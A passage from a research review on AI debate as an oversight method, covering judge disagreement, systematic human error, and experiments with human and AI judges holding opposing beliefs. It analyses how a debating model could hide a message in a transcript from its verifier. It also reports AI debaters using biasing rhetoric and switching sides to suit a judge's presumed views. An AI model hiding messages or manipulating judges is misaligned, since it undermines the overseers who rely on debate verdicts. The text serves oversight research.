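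Robustness offers some protection against disagreement between judges. Suppose a task has a fixed list of questions. If Ana and Ben differ on no more than a fraction ε of them, a robust task gives both the same result. This also works for a panel that decides each question by majority vote, provided nobody on it differs from Ana on more than a fraction ε/2 of the questions. At least half the panel must disagree with Ana on each question where the majority does, so the majority can differ from her on at most a fraction ε of the questions. The panel and all its members then reach the same conclusion, so a discursive dilemma cannot arise.

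These conditions are hard to meet. Zhang and colleagues found that raters often disagree about much more than a small fraction of answers. The contract case isn't robust at all, since changing either of its two answers can change the verdict.

### Allowing for systematic error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the oracle is consistently wrong about some questions. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a protocol for humans who are wrong about at most a fraction ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Before the debate, the critic chooses a set of at most a fraction ε of the questions. When the humans answer one of these during the debate, the critic can replace their answer with any other. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the proponent can win only with an argument that would survive any set of errors of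 that size.

Three assumptions limit this result:

- *Designers need to know how common different questions are.* Humans might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they normally receive, but trained debaters might steer towards strange questions that nearly all fall within that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that actually arise in debates avoids this problem, but we would still have to assume that humans answer most of those correctly.
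- *The critic must be able to plan its replacements in advance.* A list of them could be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of the critic at the start and asking it about each question as it comes up, but this copy would need to have thought through much of the debate already.
- *Someone has to choose ε.* Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objected that we can't measure the human error rate on questions for which we have no independent source of correct answers.

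In reply, Irving suggested comparing people's ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams that have more time. Designers could also raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little, though they would then be choosing ε for usefulness rather than safety.

Wei Dai also pointed out that the errors could all concern one topic. Suppose there are a million typical questions and ε is 1%, so the critic can change 10,000 answers. If 2,000 of the questions are about contract law, the critic can change the answers to all of them, and no argument that depends on human judgements about contract law can win.

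The protocol can also handle disagreement between judges if the critic's changes are interpreted as another judge's answers. If Ana and Ben differ on fewer than ε of the questions, the critic can replace Ana's answers with Ben's. An argument that wins is then acceptable to both of them, without anyone having to decide who is right. But the protocol is stricter than agreement requires, because the critic can also combine answers in ways that no person would. In the example with two summaries, the critic could change one "yes" to "no" and make the answers differ, even though every judge would have given matching answers.

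### Mistaken judges and judges who differ

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that current oversight protocols assume "a single human can provide a clear and correct judgement" on each subtask. In their example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a later model will secretly pursue its own goals, even after a debate has isolated that question from everything else. Bowkis and colleagues think that dividing up a problem is still useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they don't know how often this is so in alignment research. They also warn that reviewers can share biases, which adding more reviewers would not remove.

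"Clear and correct" combines two requirements. People who disagree about a fact, such as whether the defendant did something, can't all be right, but people who disagree about a question of value, such as whether a summary is long enough, may simply want different things.

For factual questions, voting on each premise can be better than voting on the conclusion. Suppose both premises in the contract case are true and each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, independently. A judge accepts both with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, so most judges will tend to reject a true conclusion:

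| | 3 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes on each premise, both results correct | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| Majority votes on the conclusion, result correct | 48% | 42% |

Here, voting on each premise separately helps the panel reach the correct conclusion, which its members tend to miss. But if one premise is false, a panel of three wrongly accepts the conclusion 17% of the time when it votes on the premises, compared with 11% when it votes on the conclusion. Both errors nearly disappear in large panels.

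The same method is harder to defend for questions of value. Suppose a town will build a road only if it is worth the money and fair to the people living nearby. If Ana, Ben and Chloe split on these two questions as they did on the contract, a debate that settles each question by majority vote will approve a road that two of them oppose. These questions have no hidden truth for the larger group to discover, so the other votes are not correcting a mistake by Ben or Chloe.

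The result could still be defended, because a group that votes on each premise can give a consistent public reason for its decision. But designers who want to respect people's overall views need a vote on the conclusion, which makes people judge the whole question, and debate was supposed to spare them that. Running a separate debate for each judge and then counting the verdicts would satisfy both aims, but it would take more work.

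Real questions often mix facts and values, and people may not know which they disagree about. Irving's suggestion of giving people more time and expertise could serve as a partial test. If their answers converge, the disagreement was probably about facts. If they still disagree, they may want different things or weigh the same facts differently, or some of them may still be wrong.

### A correct verdict can still favour one side

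The theorems so far concern which debater wins, but people also learn from what the debaters say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many honest arguments may lead to the same verdict, so a debater can choose among them for other reasons. In their example, a system correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance.

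This freedom matters more when the audience is divided. Suppose Ben's company maintains the bridge, and Ana is deciding whether to renew its contract. Both agree that the bridge is unsafe, so the debate has settled its question equally well for both. But evidence about the bridge's maintenance could turn Ana against Ben, while equally sound evidence about its design would not.

Holland and colleagues analysed how a proponent could hide a message in the transcript under the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The proponent raises or lowers each probability slightly, depending on the message. If the changes are small enough, the proponent's chance of winning moves by less than 1.5 percentage points, while the information about the message in the transcript grows with the number of steps. When K is 1, each change must be below about 0.04 percentage points, so the message would take something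 like millions of steps to become clear. Choosing which true facts to mention is probably a more practical way to influence people, but the calculation doesn't measure it.

The proposed remedy lets the critic challenge probabilities that are consistently skewed in one direction over many steps, even if no single one is wrong enough to dispute. A proponent whose probabilities are too skewed then wins less than 1% of the time, while an honest proponent with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time. The verifier has to do more work, and the check would not detect a one-sided selection of accurate evidence.

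### The verdict on debate

The theorems hold for several judges if "the correct answer" means the answer that M gives when it consults the group in a specified way. A panel that always returns one bit can replace the error-free judge in the PSPACE theorem, and a randomly sampled crowd can replace the oracle in doubly-efficient debate.

People are more likely to want a guarantee that debate will reach the conclusion they would have reached by examining everything themselves. With several judges, this guarantee does not hold in general. Even when both systems argue perfectly, debate can reject what every judge would accept, or accept what most would reject. The guarantee does hold if the judges differ on few enough questions and the task is robust to those differences, or if each judge has a separate debate. With separate debates, somebody still has to choose how to combine the verdicts.

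## What do experiments show when debate judges start from opposing beliefs?

The debate theorems can cover several judges if those judges differ on few enough questions, so it matters whether a debate itself reduces their differences. Two judges with opposing beliefs might both move towards the correct answer, or each might find that the same transcript supports what they already thought. Average accuracy can't distinguish these outcomes, because it stays the same if ten judges move from wrong to right and ten others move from right to wrong. Testing the single-judge assumption therefore requires judges with different beliefs, and separate results for each belief group. A bias that every judge shares is a different problem, because the group still behaves like one mistaken judge.

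### Opposing beliefs about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States about COVID-19 and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream scientific views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. The judges had to decide whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

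For each claim, a judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, went through three rounds of argument with a chance to ask questions, then answered again. In the debates, two copies of GPT-4o argued for "true" and "false". In the comparison condition, which researchers call *consultancy*, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one side and was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

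| Share of correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate, mainly because an adviser arguing for the wrong answer could persuade them to abandon the right one. When the adviser was assigned the wrong answer, only 39.5% of mainstream judgements stayed correct, compared with 60.9% of sceptical ones. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with the adviser for mainstream judges and 4.7 points higher for sceptics, though the difference for sceptics could be due to chance.

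Rahman and colleagues also measured how far each judge's confidence moved towards the truth, and found a similar pattern. After debate, it moved 15.3 points towards the truth for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics. With the single adviser, it moved 6.9 points towards the truth for sceptics but 12.6 points away from it for mainstream judges. Judges were still overconfident after debate, but less so than with one adviser.

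This experiment bears on the single-judge assumption because its judges had different biases. Sceptics and mainstream judges disagreed about the pandemic in general, but their accuracy on the specific claims differed by only about two percentage points before any debate. Debate hardly changed that gap, so it didn't drive the groups apart, but it had little room to bring them together. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the groups gave similar answers. Two groups that are right 71% and 69% of the time could agree on anywhere from 40% to 98% of claims.

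The comparison with the single adviser is also somewhat biased toward debate, because the 51 people who judged debates had all judged the adviser first, and the researchers picked them for thoughtful engagement and well-argued reasons.

### Judges who start with the wrong answer

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) started with a much larger gap. Its questions concerned ten scientific and technological discoveries, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or have not managed to build reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific statements that followed from the general ones, for example that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, or that it funded research into them and concluded that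 they weren't viable. Each person then either read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single adviser, and chose between the specific statements again.

| Share of correct answers | Before debate | After debate | Before single adviser | After single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the general topic | 61.7% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Wrong about the general topic | 20.0% | 44.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
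| Everyone | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The overall rise in accuracy after debate was statistically significant (p = .028). Of the 92 people who judged debates, 19 switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Accuracy did not improve with the single adviser, but confidence rose more, from 57 to 73 points out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 for debate.

These judges also differed in their starting beliefs, and debate partly closed the gap between the groups, from 42 points to 26. After debate, people who began with the wrong general belief were still wrong more often than right. If we pair one judge from each group and assume their errors are independent, the chance that they give the same answer rises only from 43% to 48%.

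The groups were also small, and neither group's gain is significant on its own after correcting for the number of tests. By chance, the debate judges started ten points below the judges who had an adviser, so part of their gain may be a drift back towards an even split. Sampling error could explain the difference between the two final accuracies, 57.6% and 48.8%.

In another condition, the researchers asked people a different specific question on the same general topic after the debate. Those who had started with the wrong general belief answered correctly 47.9% of the time, compared with 31.3% on the question they answered before the debate. For those who had started with the right belief, accuracy was 70.7%, compared with 73.2% before. This suggests that some of the correction carries over, but overall accuracy was 58.4%, which wasn't significantly better than guessing.

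### AI judges can move further apart

Developers would like AI models to judge debates too, since people are slow and expensive. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the age, politics, religion and COVID-19 beliefs of each human participant and asked it to judge as that person would. These persona judges reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona.

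The persona judges were less successful at imitating people. They gave the same verdict as the person they were imitating 66% of the time, while GPT-4o without a persona matched that person's verdict 68% of the time. Given how accurate the persona judges and the humans were, they would have agreed on about 61% of claims even if their errors were unrelated. Persona judges may therefore be good at checking claims, but their verdicts are weak evidence of how people with those beliefs would respond.

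The October 2026 experiments assigned beliefs to AI judges more directly, by stating either the true or the false general belief in the model's instructions. The same debates then had different effects on different models:

| AI judge | Given the true belief: before and after debate | Given the false belief: before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4%, 93.4% | 13.1%, 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4%, 99.5% | 16.7%, 5.6% |
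| GPT-4o | 89.9%, 94.9% | 17.7%, 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.0%, 100% | 6.1%, 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0%, 100% | 3.5%, 20.2% |

GPT-5.2's overall accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5% because debate made one of its two versions more accurate and the other less accurate. The gap between them grew from 70 points to 94. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern to a lesser degree, while debate helped both versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

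This is the clearest case of judges moving apart after reading the same debates, but role-play could explain it. The instructions told each model to judge from its assigned perspective and also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may have been giving more weight to the first instruction. The human judges did not diverge in this way.

When the judges had no assigned beliefs, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these models probably knew most of the facts already.

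### Panels, voting and deliberation

A panel can produce one verdict even if its members still disagree after the debate. To test voting, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial panels of three. The majority's answer was right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried with people.

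Those averages combine panels with very different results. After debate, the majority was right 83.3% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, and 41.7% when most had started with the false one.

The researchers built the AI panels in pairs that differed only in one judge's assigned belief, so these panels show more precisely how much one member can matter. With three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the majority was right 95.5% of the time when two copies had the true belief and 12.1% when only one did. With seven copies, it was right 91.9% of the time when four had the true belief and 20.7% when three did. Increasing the panel from three to seven judges didn't significantly improve the final accuracy of any method. Most of the error came from beliefs that the researchers had assigned to nearly half the judges or more, not from chance.

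Letting judges talk to each other helped less than voting. People who discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes were no more accurate afterwards (62.2%, down from 63.0%), although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When one person deliberated with two AI judges who argued opposite sides, the person's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance. Among copies of Claude Sonnet 4, requiring a consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that drop occurred in panels whose majority had started with the true belief, where accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

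Judges in the minority gave way much more often than judges in the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, 25% of minority judges changed their answer during deliberation, compared with 8% of majority judges. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 54% and 5%. Whether giving way helped depended on how varied the panel was:

| Panel of seven AI judges | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
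|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models and personas | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the varied panels, deliberation raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform panels, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. The researchers varied the models and personas together, so we can't tell which caused the difference. They also didn't test voting in varied panels.

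Deliberation made members of the uniform panels more alike, as the single-judge assumption requires, but it did so by moving them toward the majority view, whether or not that view was right.

### Biases that all judges share

Some experiments study weaknesses common to most people. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read AI debates about detective stories and pick the culprit. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's arguments to use jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or *anchoring*, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to whatever they hear first. They applied each technique to the right side in some debates and the wrong side in others, to separate its influence from the strength of the case.

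The techniques shifted verdicts towards the side using them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that moved at least one of six AI judges towards the side using the technique and none away from it, so less carefully selected rhetoric might have a smaller effect.

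They treated these biases as common to all judges and didn't tailor arguments to individuals, so the result challenges the premise that judges make no systematic errors but doesn't test the single-judge assumption. There is a hint that people differed, since the 88 participants who correctly identified which side was using a biasing technique chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But each person judged only one debate, so we can't tell whether some people are consistently better at noticing rhetoric or just happened to notice it that time.

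Speaking order may be another shared bias, although the evidence conflicts. In the detective debates, people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two, so the stories where it spoke second may have been harder. In the October 2026 experiments, three small open models favoured the argument they read first, and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear preference.

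Judges may also share a bias toward trusting AI. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that a language model was usually but not always right, and let them question it about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. This made people defer less to the model's preferred answer and made them more accurate when that answer was wrong, but it had no significant effect on overall accuracy. People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, while the model alone was right 75% of the time.

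In a second experiment, 106 people answered 48 such questions each, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half also received the model's suggestions about what to check. They did no better (73%) than the others (74%), and both groups became more confident in the model's answers after research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues gave all participants the same reason to trust the model, so these experiments also concern a bias that judges share.

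### Debaters who know the judge

When judges differ, debaters can gain by finding out who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested whether AI models would use information about the judge this way when debating moral dilemmas and disputed matters of opinion. They first asked four models for their own views, repeating and rewording each question, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. Then they described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, one model put duty before retribution, so they described its judge as a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice.

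All four models often abandoned their own view for the one the judge seemed to hold, but they rarely did so without a description of the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates. However, the models were more persuasive when they argued for what they had originally said they believed.

The described biases varied by model and question, but Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate, and it was given no persona and told to be objective. The experiment therefore shows that debaters will adapt to a judge, but not whether this adaptation would lead two judges with opposing values to different verdicts.

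Rahman and colleagues come closest to testing what happens when debaters adapt to a judge's beliefs. In one version of their experiment, the debaters knew the persona judge's beliefs and were told to use them to be more persuasive. Accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 77.3% when the debaters didn't know the beliefs. Adapting to the judge did not visibly reduce accuracy on factual claims with one debater assigned to each side, perhaps because both debaters could do it. If debaters could choose their side, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, both might choose the one the judge already favoured, leaving nobody to argue the other.

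### How to test disputes about values

Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a correct answer, because researchers need one to measure accuracy. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* left out subjective questions because a change of mind about them wouldn't show that a judge had improved. The evidence that judges converge therefore comes from factual questions. When Carro and colleagues used moral and opinion questions, their AI judge picked the same side of a question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating. They suspect that the judge's own prior beliefs played a large part. If people behave similarly, judges with opposing values would mostly continue to disagree, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one AI judge and some sides may have been easier to defend.

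A direct test could use a question like the one about the town's road, with the facts fixed. Suppose the road would cost £4 million, save 5,000 commuters ten minutes a day and bring traffic past 200 homes. Researchers would ask people whether the town should build it, ask again in different words a few weeks later, and keep those who gave the same answer both times. This would exclude most people whose disagreement was only noise. Half the supporters and half the opponents would then read a debate, while the rest read a neutral summary of the same facts. Everyone would give a verdict and say what they believed about each fact, so the researchers could tell whether people who changed their verdict had changed their factual beliefs or their priorities.

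Such an experiment would need to be larger than the existing ones. Suppose 80% of the original supporters and 20% of the original opponents favour the road after reading the summary, and debate would change these figures to 70% and 30%. Researchers would need about 145 people in each of the four groups, or 580 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting this change. Another 290 could read debates in which the debaters knew each judge's values. If their verdicts differed from those of people who read the ordinary debates, the tailoring of the arguments would have affected the outcome, since the facts were the same.

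To test debate, researchers could give some supporters and some opponents a full day with the documents and a chance to question experts. Debate would pass if it moved judges on each side towards the verdicts that these better-informed members of their own side reached, even if the two sides ended up further apart. Agreement alone would be the wrong measure of success, because a skilled debater might talk everyone into the same view.
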